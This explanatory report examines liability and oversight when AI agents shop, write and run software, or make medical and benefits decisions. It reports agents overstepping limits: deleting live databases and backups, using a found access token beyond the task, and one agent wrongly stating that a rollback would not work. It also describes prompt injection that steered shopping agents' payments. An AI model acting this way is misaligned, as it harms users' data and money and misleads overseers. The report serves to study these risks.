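Its replacement, ChatGPT Wallet, launched on November 13, 2026. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a purchase works. The customer adds a card once. Before each purchase, they review the items, the total and the chosen card, then approve with a fingerprint, Face ID or a similar check. The card network issues a token, and the charge goes to the real card. So far, only adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible American cards can use the wallet.

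ChatGPT Wallet still requires the customer to approve each purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to relax this requirement and let users delegate more over time. When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June, they also planned for agents to eventually pay without a manual checkout each time (Axios, *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, 2026). Wagman says an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button", and thinks the approval step should be removed.

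Many consumers may not yet want an AI agent to pay for them. In a survey by a company in the industry, reported by The Paypers, only 13.9% of consumers said they would trust an agent to complete a purchase, and 44.3% said they would limit its spending to €100 or less. But people's answers about a product they have never used are a poor guide to what they will do once it is convenient.

The approval step also creates a record of the purchase that the user authorized the agent to make, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). That record protects a customer whose agent buys something else. But if the screen listed wired headphones and the customer approved them without reading closely, the same record will count against the customer.

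### Misread instructions and changes of mind

A cardholder who disputes an ordinary charge usually knows whether they made it, but when a customer complains about an agent's purchase, the bank will find it hard to tell whether the agent made a mistake or the customer changed their mind.

As shopping agents improve, a complaint becomes weaker evidence that the agent made a mistake. Suppose agents make 10,000 purchases and misread the instruction in 1% of them, and all 100 of those customers complain. Customers also regret 4% of the correct purchases, and a quarter of the customers who regret them wrongly blame the agent. That adds 99 complaints, so about half of all complaints are justified. If better agents misread only 0.2% of instructions, there will be 20 justified complaints and about 100 unjustified ones.

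A signed record of the instruction helps when the instruction is specific. A bank or an arbitrator can check whether the headphones were wireless and cost less than $70, but nobody can check in the same way whether they were "comfortable enough for a long flight". Wagman points out that a signature on one of Google's mandates can prove what the customer authorized, but not that the agent understood the customer's preferences or acted in the customer's interest.

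Banks often don't have a record of what the customer asked the agent to do. *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that six banks, including NatWest, Bank of America and Capital One, called in September for an auditable one. The company that runs the agent has the conversation, so it is in the best position to learn from mistakes. But it may also have a reason to blame the customer, who would be arguing against a company that holds the records. British bank customers were in that position when they disputed cash withdrawals in the early 1990s.

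Agents also create new false declines. Shops have spent years tuning their defenses against automated buyers, and Pogorelec notes that their fraud systems may refuse or cancel genuine purchases by agents. OpenAI is working on this problem with several fraud-detection and payment companies. In June, a Visa executive told Fortune (2026) that the network was changing its tokens and the data it collects for agent purchases.

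Agents could improve the feedback on false declines. An agent can log every refusal and ask the customer whether the purchase was genuine. If agent companies shared those logs, issuers would get evidence they now mostly lack.

### Experiments with shopping agents

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of whether agents buy what people ask for. It used a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions, each specifying a product's features, options and maximum price. A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement. The best model succeeded 29% of the time, and human experts succeeded 59% of the time.

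Today's agents are far more capable than that model, so the 29% is only of historical interest. The human score is more useful. People trying to follow a written instruction in a large catalog failed four times out of ten by this strict standard. Customers who shop for themselves also make mistakes, so an agent doesn't need a perfect record to be an improvement.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, simulated a market in which 100 customer agents looked for restaurants or home-improvement contractors among 300 businesses that also used agents. Customer agents tended to take the first acceptable offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

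The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the customers, with methods ranging from fake credentials to prompt injection, which places instructions meant to take control of the agent in text that it reads. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every method. Under prompt injection, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses. Companies have since replaced these models, and the market was artificial, so the results don't predict how often current agents would be manipulated. But they show that customers with the same spending limit can face very different risks, depending on which model their agent uses.

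*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a mock online shop, randomly varying the order of products and their prices, ratings and labels. Agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products, and a model update could change which ones. A product's position on the page strongly affected their choices, in ways that differed between models. Sellers could also raise their share of sales by tailoring product descriptions to the agents. All of this can happen without a thief or a false claim, so there would be no fraud for a fraud model to detect.

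### Cards, instant transfers and stablecoins

How easily a customer can recover from a bad purchase depends partly on how the agent paid. Agents can pay by card, with a push payment such as an instant bank transfer, or with stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Google's protocol has an extension for paying with stablecoins.

| What went wrong with the $64 purchase | Card | Instant transfer | Stablecoin |
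|---|---|---|---|
| The shop never ships | Chargeback, which the shop's bank must cover if the shop can't pay | Hard to recall, though British rules refund many scam victims | The buyer usually depends on the shop, or on someone freezing the tokens in time |
| The shop ships something other than what the agent ordered | Chargeback | The buyer depends on the shop or a court | The buyer depends on the shop or a court |
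| The agent orders the wrong thing and the shop ships it | Return, if the shop or the law allows it | Same | Same |

It is unclear how the British refund rule applies when a criminal deceives an agent and the customer never sees the payment.

The last row matters most for agents that misread instructions. The shop has done nothing wrong, so the customer needs a right to return the goods, whatever the payment method. In the EU and the UK, buyers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This avoids the feedback problem, because nobody has to work out whether the agent made a mistake or the customer had second thoughts. The customer could return the headphones, usually paying the return postage. The right does not cover flights or hotel rooms for fixed dates, so it wouldn't help the family with the wrong weekend. The United States has no general federal right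 to return an online purchase.

An agent may also choose the payment method. The six banks warned that agents could steer users toward methods with weaker protections, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Banks have a commercial reason to give this warning because they earn fees from card payments, but some other methods do protect buyers less. If an agent accepted a merchant's 2% discount for paying in stablecoins, the buyer would save $1.28 on the headphones but give up the option of a chargeback.

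### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The theft shows what can happen when someone hijacks an AI tool with access to important systems and payments can't be recalled, although no shopping agent was involved.

Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes the attack using the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on the team that managed Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance found the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the hackers had already learned about his colleagues. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and got him to download a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet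 developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs outgoing payments.

Within four minutes, attackers had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets. Unauthorized withdrawals continued for nearly four hours and totaled $6.34 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). The losses averaged at least $26 million a minute, compared with about $10 million a minute at Knight Capital in 2012. An overall withdrawal limit of $1 million a minute would have kept Binance's loss over the same period to at most $240 million, though it would also have delayed customers on a busy day.

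By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the stolen assets. Binance promised to cover all customer losses and reported that it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). This compensation comes from the company's own resources, so customers of a smaller exchange, with no card network or acquirer behind it, might have got much less.

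Security experts disagree about the part AI played in the Binance theft. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the victim's own AI tool was the only new element. The other steps relied on methods such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and he said, "None of it required a model." Eric Schiffer saw the theft as the start of a wave of AI hacking (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*), but he gave that warning on October 30, before Binance had disclosed how the attack worked. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also said that AI was making hacking much easier, but he was speaking about attackers' abilities in general (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*).

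The published sequence fits Segal's account better. The tool helped the hackers move from one engineer's computer to two others, and they then used stolen credentials and a script for the theft. It is unclear whether they needed the tool, since they might have reached those computers another way. The break-in became a $6.3 billion loss because the signing service accepted the script and nobody stopped the withdrawals for hours. A company that gives an AI tool access to its payment systems should therefore limit what those systems will pay out, even to someone with valid credentials.

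Segal also pointed out that feedback may come late, because an employee who suspects that a job interview was fake has to admit to looking for another job before anyone can investigate. He did not know whether this had happened at Binance.

### Spending limits and shared mistakes

Spending limits work even if the agent has misunderstood everything, provided that a system outside the agent enforces them. But if a customer sets a limit of $100 per purchase and no monthly total, a dishonest shop can still manipulate the agent into buying ten items for $90 each. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) raises the risk that a shopping assignment gives software access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires. A token that works only at one merchant and for one amount avoids this.

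Some products have no built-in limits. In August 2026, Binance launched Agent OS, which lets customers' AI agents trade cryptocurrency on their accounts. Users have to control the risk themselves by setting limits on subaccounts, according to a summary in OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss* (2026).

Individual limits also do little about correlated errors, which can cause large total losses even if no customer exceeds the limit. Suppose 200,000 customers use agents that run on the same model, each with a $100 limit, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of being fooled. If the failures are independent, about 200 customers lose money, up to $20,000 in total. If the agents all fail together, because one web page can fool every agent that reads it, there is a 0.1% chance that all 200,000 customers lose money, up to $20 million in total.

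Such a loss could be hard for any one issuing bank to notice, because the customers would be spread across many banks and each payment would look normal. The agent company and the shop's acquirer would see the surge in orders much sooner. The agent company could cap its agents' combined hourly spending at an unfamiliar shop, then raise the cap once customers have received their goods.

Agents are also easier to stop in an emergency than a card system, because customers can still shop for themselves. This fallback is tolerable as long as most people remain used to shopping without an agent.

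### Who pays under present rules

American debit card rules give customers little protection when an agent exceeds its instructions. Regulation E counts a payment as unauthorized only if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit. If the customer gave a person the card or its details, that person's payments generally don't count as unauthorized until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer use them. Under the official commentary, someone who lends a card to a relative is fully liable if the relative spends more than they agreed. By the same reasoning, the customer would have to pay for the wired headphones. But the rule refers to a person, and it is unclear whether an agent, or the company that runs it, counts as one.

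Credit card customers have somewhat different grounds for a dispute. A charge is unauthorized only if the user lacked even apparent authority, which is hard to argue when the customer gave the agent the card. A customer can also dispute goods that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. That helps if the shop sends the wrong headphones, but not if the agent ordered the wrong ones. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) promises to preserve card protections for "eligible disputes", which does not add protection against an agent's mistaken order.

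In the EU and the UK, a payment is authorized if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. A customer who signs a mandate in advance has probably consented to whatever the agent buys within its terms. One possible remedy for card payments is a refund, which the customer can request within eight weeks if the authorization did not state an exact amount and the charge was more than the customer could reasonably have expected. Someone whose agent renewed a €300 insurance policy for €900 might use this rule, but the bank could reply that the agent accepted an exact price at the checkout.

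British credit card issuers also share a seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract on purchases of more than £100 and up to £30,000, but only if the seller has done something wrong. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover injury and damage to property or data, not money that an agent wasted.

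British retailers are preparing for agents without knowing how these questions will be settled. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* draws on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk staff at online retailers. It describes liability as unresolved and looks to a review by the Financial Conduct Authority, the British financial regulator, to address it.

### Proposals for sharing the losses

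The six banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction and to be more open about how agents make decisions. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents. These measures would give the parties better evidence in a dispute, but someone would still have to decide who pays.

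According to PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney proposed at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Wagman would assign the losses in advance to whoever could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. When the card networks introduced chip cards, they similarly made the party that had not adopted the technology pay for certain counterfeit fraud.

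By that test, the provider should pay for most misread instructions, since only it can improve the model. Paying would also give it a reason to improve the model, the same incentive Ross Anderson thought American banks had when they couldn't blame their customers. But if providers had to refund every purchase that a customer called a mistake, they would also pay for many purchases that customers merely regretted.

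A narrower rule could limit this problem by making the provider pay only when the purchase broke a condition that a third party can check, such as "wireless", "under $70" or "refundable". Customers would bear the risk of vague instructions unless they could return the goods. The rule could lead providers to ask about important conditions before buying, but it could also lead them to record as few as possible, so regulators would probably have to specify which conditions the record must include.

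Wagman also wants a duty of loyalty, because a provider that earns money from merchants has an interest in what the agent buys. OpenAI takes no share of purchases through its wallet at launch. If it or a competitor starts taking one, customers will find it hard to tell an agent's mistake from a paid recommendation. A refund rule based on the customer's stated conditions would not cover a purchase that met them all but cost $10 more than necessary.

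## AI agents that write software and run computer systems

A spending limit caps what a shopping agent can lose, but a company has no equally simple way to cap the damage from an agent that changes its software or runs its computers. Agents already do a lot of this work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and nearly half of those actions were in software engineering.

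How well the four conditions hold depends on whether the agent proposes a change to a program, releases the change to users, acts directly on a live system, or disconnects computers during a suspected attack.

| | Propose a change | Release it | Act on a live system | Disconnect computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Tests take minutes, but miss many faults | Fast for crashes, slow for subtle faults | Fast for an outage, slow for damaged data | Staff can inspect the computer afterwards |
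| Reversibility | Reject the change | Restore the old code, but not what it did | Only with a backup or a delay | Reconnect, though lost work time stays lost |
| Stakes | Reviewers' time | Up to every user | Everything the agent can reach | From one laptop to a whole hospital |
| Standing rule on losses | Hardly needed | None by default | None by default | None by default |

### What automated tests can show

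Most programmers keep their code under version control, which stores every past version. A developer or agent proposes a change by opening a pull request, which others can inspect before they merge it into the main version. Automated tests then run parts of the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

Suppose an agent writes code for an online shop that takes 10% off orders over $50. A test can confirm within seconds that a $64 order now costs $57.60. But if customers who reload the page get the discount twice, the tests won't catch it unless someone thought to check for that. If the agent also wrote the tests, it may have made the same wrong assumption in the code and the tests.

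A change can also pass every test and still be badly written. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) called correctness "table stakes" and asked whether a project's maintainers would merge an agent's change. FrontierCode is a benchmark from the coding company Cognition in which agents try to fix real, difficult problems in open-source projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines tests the agent hasn't seen with criteria that maintainers wrote, such as following the project's conventions.

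Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced stricter criteria and larger tasks. The best model in the launch results, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version.

A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero and the others get partial or full marks, so these scores are not the percentage of changes that a maintainer would merge. If all tasks count equally, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions must have met the essential criteria. If the solutions that met them averaged 90%, about half did. The tasks are harder than most everyday changes, so agents probably do better in ordinary work, but they still often fall short of what maintainers want on difficult problems.

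### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its developers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of these developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The paper's main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, an increase to about 1.5 times the earlier level, after adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month.

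The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes, and the company filled the gap mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

People approved about half of all pull requests without comment throughout the period. They may have read some of these carefully, but each reviewer was handling twice as many changes as before. The company was moving away from supervising each case, though it still reviewed far more of its decisions individually than a card issuer does.

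Reviewers elsewhere are also commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of 224 organizations, found that between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their initial level for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, although one might expect them to know the code less well.

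### Whether reverts measure mistakes

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts (changes that cancel earlier ones) fell slightly as a share of pull requests, even as output doubled and human review declined. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but only weak evidence that the error rate stayed the same.

The measured share of reverts can fall simply because output is growing, since the researchers counted how many new pull requests were reverts and did not follow each change to see if someone later canceled it. Suppose developers make 1,000 changes in one month and 2,000 in the next, and always revert 2% of changes a month later. The second month has 20 reverts among 2,000 changes, or 1%, although the code is no better. Output at the company grew more slowly than this, so the distortion was probably smaller.

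The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. The study estimates that pull requests per developer grew by 80% and reverts per developer by 40%, so the share fell by about a fifth.

Developers also often repair a fault with new code instead of reverting the change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than overall output, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. They found that developers who merged an AI-written change were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature. This check would miss fixes by colleagues and faults that appeared later.

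Finally, a security hole can't prompt a revert until someone finds it. Until then, the change stays in the records as a success, as does a fraudulent payment that the cardholder overlooks. Reverts would be a better measure if the company also had experts thoroughly inspect a random sample of merged changes.

### Undoing a release

Version control can restore the old version of the shop's discount software in minutes, but it can't recover the headphones that customers bought too cheaply. If the new version also overwrote customers' addresses, the old version will run with the wrong addresses until someone repairs them. If the new version published customers' addresses, no repair will make them private again.

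Releasing a change to a few customers first limits how many it can harm, but only if someone notices the fault before the wider release. The double discount might go unnoticed, since customers who benefit from it have little reason to complain.

### Three agents that deleted live systems

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that a "code and action freeze" was meant to prevent any changes at the time. The freeze evidently left the agent able to delete data. Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback that the agent had told him would not work. Replit then began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

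An outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 is more disputed. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, engineers let Amazon's Kiro agent make changes to a system that helps customers track their costs. The agent deleted and recreated the system's environment, interrupting the service for 13 hours. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

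Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, not AI, and says the same mistake could happen with any developer tool. It also says the outage affected one service in one region and that no customers contacted the company about it. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the agent could choose to delete the environment only because someone had given it too much access. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so a person is again involved before an agent can act.

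The clearest recorded case is that of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent made by Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the start-up's live database and the attached backups with a single command. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to the customer's whole account, far more than the task required. A deletion made through Railway's website could be undone within 48 hours, but commands sent by software took effect at once. The agent's command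 also made the backups appear to be gone.

Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data, but later restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, including backup deletions, no matter how the command is sent. The agent could still make the same mistake, but the customer would have two days to undo it.

Other victims may be less lucky. The Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a show that can't air because an agent with access to the production server deleted the finished season.

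### How often agents act without approval

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve each action by default, but many users changed this setting. According to Anthropic, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that at least some experienced users had switched from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

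Use appeared more cautious in Anthropic's wider sample, which covers agents that its customers built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these judgments from limited context, and Anthropic could not see every safeguard its customers had.

A figure of 0.8% per action can still be high for a long task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly and independently, an agent that took 100 actions would have a

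1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%

chance of taking at least one. In practice they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, and most emails to customers do no harm. The 0.8% says how often an action can't be undone, but nothing about how much damage it would do.

When people have to approve each action, they rarely refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests. To find out how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an approval request. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests.

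The check and the testers together would have stopped 89.6%, hardly more than the check alone, because the testers caught only six commands that it missed. But the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at risk, and people may read more carefully when they could lose their own work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its customers could safely do without the interruptions.

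The automated check also did better in Anthropic's data from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team plans, but it still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

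People seem to contribute more before the work starts than during it. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but 3% of individual actions. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

Other companies have also replaced most approval requests with software. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 took place in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what the agent can change or connect to. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the first agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person. At Cursor, only about 7% of chats that use its automatic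 review interrupt the user.

Card issuers work similarly, with software that approves nearly all transactions and refuses a few. But a wrong refusal does less harm here than at a shop's checkout, because the reviewing software gives the agent a reason, and the agent can try something else or ask the user, who knows what the task was. The company can therefore find out about many of its false alarms, which a card issuer usually can't.

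### Snapshots, delays and narrow permissions

Engineers can make an agent's mistakes easier to undo by taking a snapshot, a saved copy of a system at one moment, before the agent acts. If a company takes a snapshot every hour and a fault occurs at a random time, restoring the latest one loses half an hour of data on average. The lost data includes genuine records, such as orders customers placed after the snapshot. Restoring a snapshot also doesn't undo emails the agent has sent or payments it has made.

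An undo option helps only if it lasts longer than it takes someone to notice the mistake. Railway's 48-hour delay is long enough for a deleted database, which stops a business immediately. It would be useless if an agent slightly altered old invoices and nobody looked at them until the annual audit. Most card fraud is noticed within the 60-day limit for disputing a charge.

The agent must also be unable to delete the backups. PocketOS had backups, but the command that deleted its database deleted them too. A backup in a separate account, for which the agent had no password, would have been safer.

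Narrow permissions prevent some mistakes altogether. Railway offered tokens that worked for only one project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the company's design made the broadest type the easiest to create. In the OpenAI snapshot, about 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox, which suggests that tight limits need not be very disruptive. But even a narrow permission may cover something valuable. An agent with permission to update a customer database can also fill it with wrong entries.

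### Disconnecting computers during a suspected attack

Approval by a person takes time, and during an attack on a company's network, time can be expensive. Suppose security software estimates that a computer is under attack with probability *p*. It can disconnect the computer at once or wait *t* minutes for an analyst to decide. Let *d* be the damage an attacker does per minute, and *C* the cost of disconnecting a computer that was not under attack. If the analyst always decides correctly, disconnecting at once is cheaper when

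*p* × *d* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *d* × *t*).

The rule resembles the one for refusing a card payment, except that the loss grows with the waiting time. The results below use invented figures of $100 of damage per minute and a 30-minute wait.

- An employee's laptop costs $200 to disconnect by mistake, so the threshold is about 6%.
- A shop's main server costs $50,000, so the threshold is about 94% and the software should usually wait.
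- At night, when the analyst takes eight hours to respond, the threshold for the same server falls to about 51%.

A company with a night shift can therefore leave more of these decisions to people, but in some attacks even a quick analyst is too slow. The Binance thieves took about $26 million a minute on average. If wrongly pausing withdrawals would have cost Binance $5 million and an analyst needed ten minutes, the threshold would have been under 2%.

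Three of the four conditions hold fairly well for disconnecting a single laptop. Staff can examine the laptop afterwards to see whether the alarm was right. If it was wrong, they can reconnect the laptop, and the employee has lost an hour or so. Disconnecting a hospital's medication records is very different, because a mistake could injure a patient, and reconnecting the records would not undo the injury.

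Attackers can also set off false alarms to make a company's automatic defenses shut down its own service. A single faulty rule can affect many computers at once. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, although the update was not an automated response to a suspected attack. A sensible compromise is to let an agent disconnect a few laptops an hour by itself but require a person's approval to disconnect shared servers or larger numbers of laptops.

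### Who compensates customers

When a card payment goes wrong, laws and network rules determine who pays. No such rules cover a car rental business that lost its booking software because an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database. At least four companies could have prevented the loss: PocketOS by keeping a separate backup, Railway by delaying the deletion, Cursor by blocking the command, and Anthropic by training its model to check before deleting anything.

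The rental business would probably have to claim first under its contract with PocketOS. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability in such contracts, sometimes to a small part of the possible loss. After the CrowdStrike crash, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that their contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. A customer collecting a rental car has no contract with any of the software companies, and American and British courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. The EU's new product liability rules don't cover these losses, because they exclude data used for professional purposes.

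A standing rule modeled on the chargeback could require the company that runs a service to pay its customers a fixed amount for each hour of an outage. The company would then recover the money from whichever supplier had failed to provide a required safeguard, such as delayed deletion. Customers would not have to find out which company was at fault. But the fixed amount would match their losses less closely than a chargeback does, since the loss in card fraud is usually the price of the purchase. An hour without booking software might cost one rental business nothing and another a day's income.

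Insurance could cover the larger losses, but insurers need to know how often agents cause damage. Cyera, which sells data security products, lists 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused harm without an attacker. Insurers can't calculate a rate from this list because it leaves out both the incidents that companies kept quiet and the number of tasks that agents completed safely.

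## Automated decisions about patients, benefit claimants and job applicants

Software now helps to decide about prescriptions, insurance cover, public benefits and job applications. The people affected often have no fallback comparable to trying a second card when the first is declined. The harm is also harder to value in money. An insurer can estimate the cost of an hour without booking software more easily than that of a stroke, a delayed operation or a missed job.

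### What software may decide alone

| Use | What software may decide alone | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing prescriptions in Utah | At first nothing, later renewals of listed drugs | Start a new drug, change a dose or settle a doubtful case |
| Approving treatment under Medicare's WISeR model | Approvals | Refuse, which only a licensed clinician may do |
| Renewing Medicaid coverage | Renewals, if the state's data show that the person still qualifies | End coverage before the state has asked the person for information |
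| Screening job applicants in New York City | Approvals and rejections | Run without a recent bias audit and notice to applicants |

Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for people over 65, started a program called WISeR in six states in January 2026. It covers a short list of treatments, such as nerve stimulator implants and some knee surgery. A doctor can ask a technology company for approval in advance, or treat the patient and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Medicare pays the company a share of the spending it prevents, so the company has a financial reason to refuse, as Bank of America had when it rejected cardholders' claims. To counter this, Medicare adjusts the payment for quality and lets doctors resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

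A clinician may sign a decision after little review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process concerned payment for treatment patients had already received.

Medicaid covers people with low incomes. Before a state asks anyone for documents, it must try to renew their coverage from data it already holds, such as wage records. If the data are not enough, the state sends them a form.

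New York City's hiring law does not require employers to have a person review applications or to give reasons for their decisions. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found bias audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke it.

### Utah's prescription pilot

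The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
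3. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
4. It sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

For the first 250 patients, a physician must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after it is made. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will review a 10% sample in the second phase, but the agreement requires them to review every decision.

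When the pilot opened in January 2026, Medical Economics (2026) described it as letting AI approve some prescription renewals without a physician's signature. Seven months later, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare, so a physician was approving every renewal. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

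In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it began. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every decision (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That reason will no longer apply once the second phase starts, because a physician will not review every decision.

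Utah has moved on to harder tasks. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has allowed the company Nolla Health to use AI to write first prescriptions for acne, also with three stages of physician review. This is harder than renewing a prescription because a renewal relies on a diagnosis that a doctor has already made. Another of the three pilots that Utah added in October covers care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

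### The first five months of results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results as percentages. Applied to 1,000 requests, they look like this:

| What the AI did | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Passed the case to a physician (280) | 193 | 87 (found this overly cautious) |

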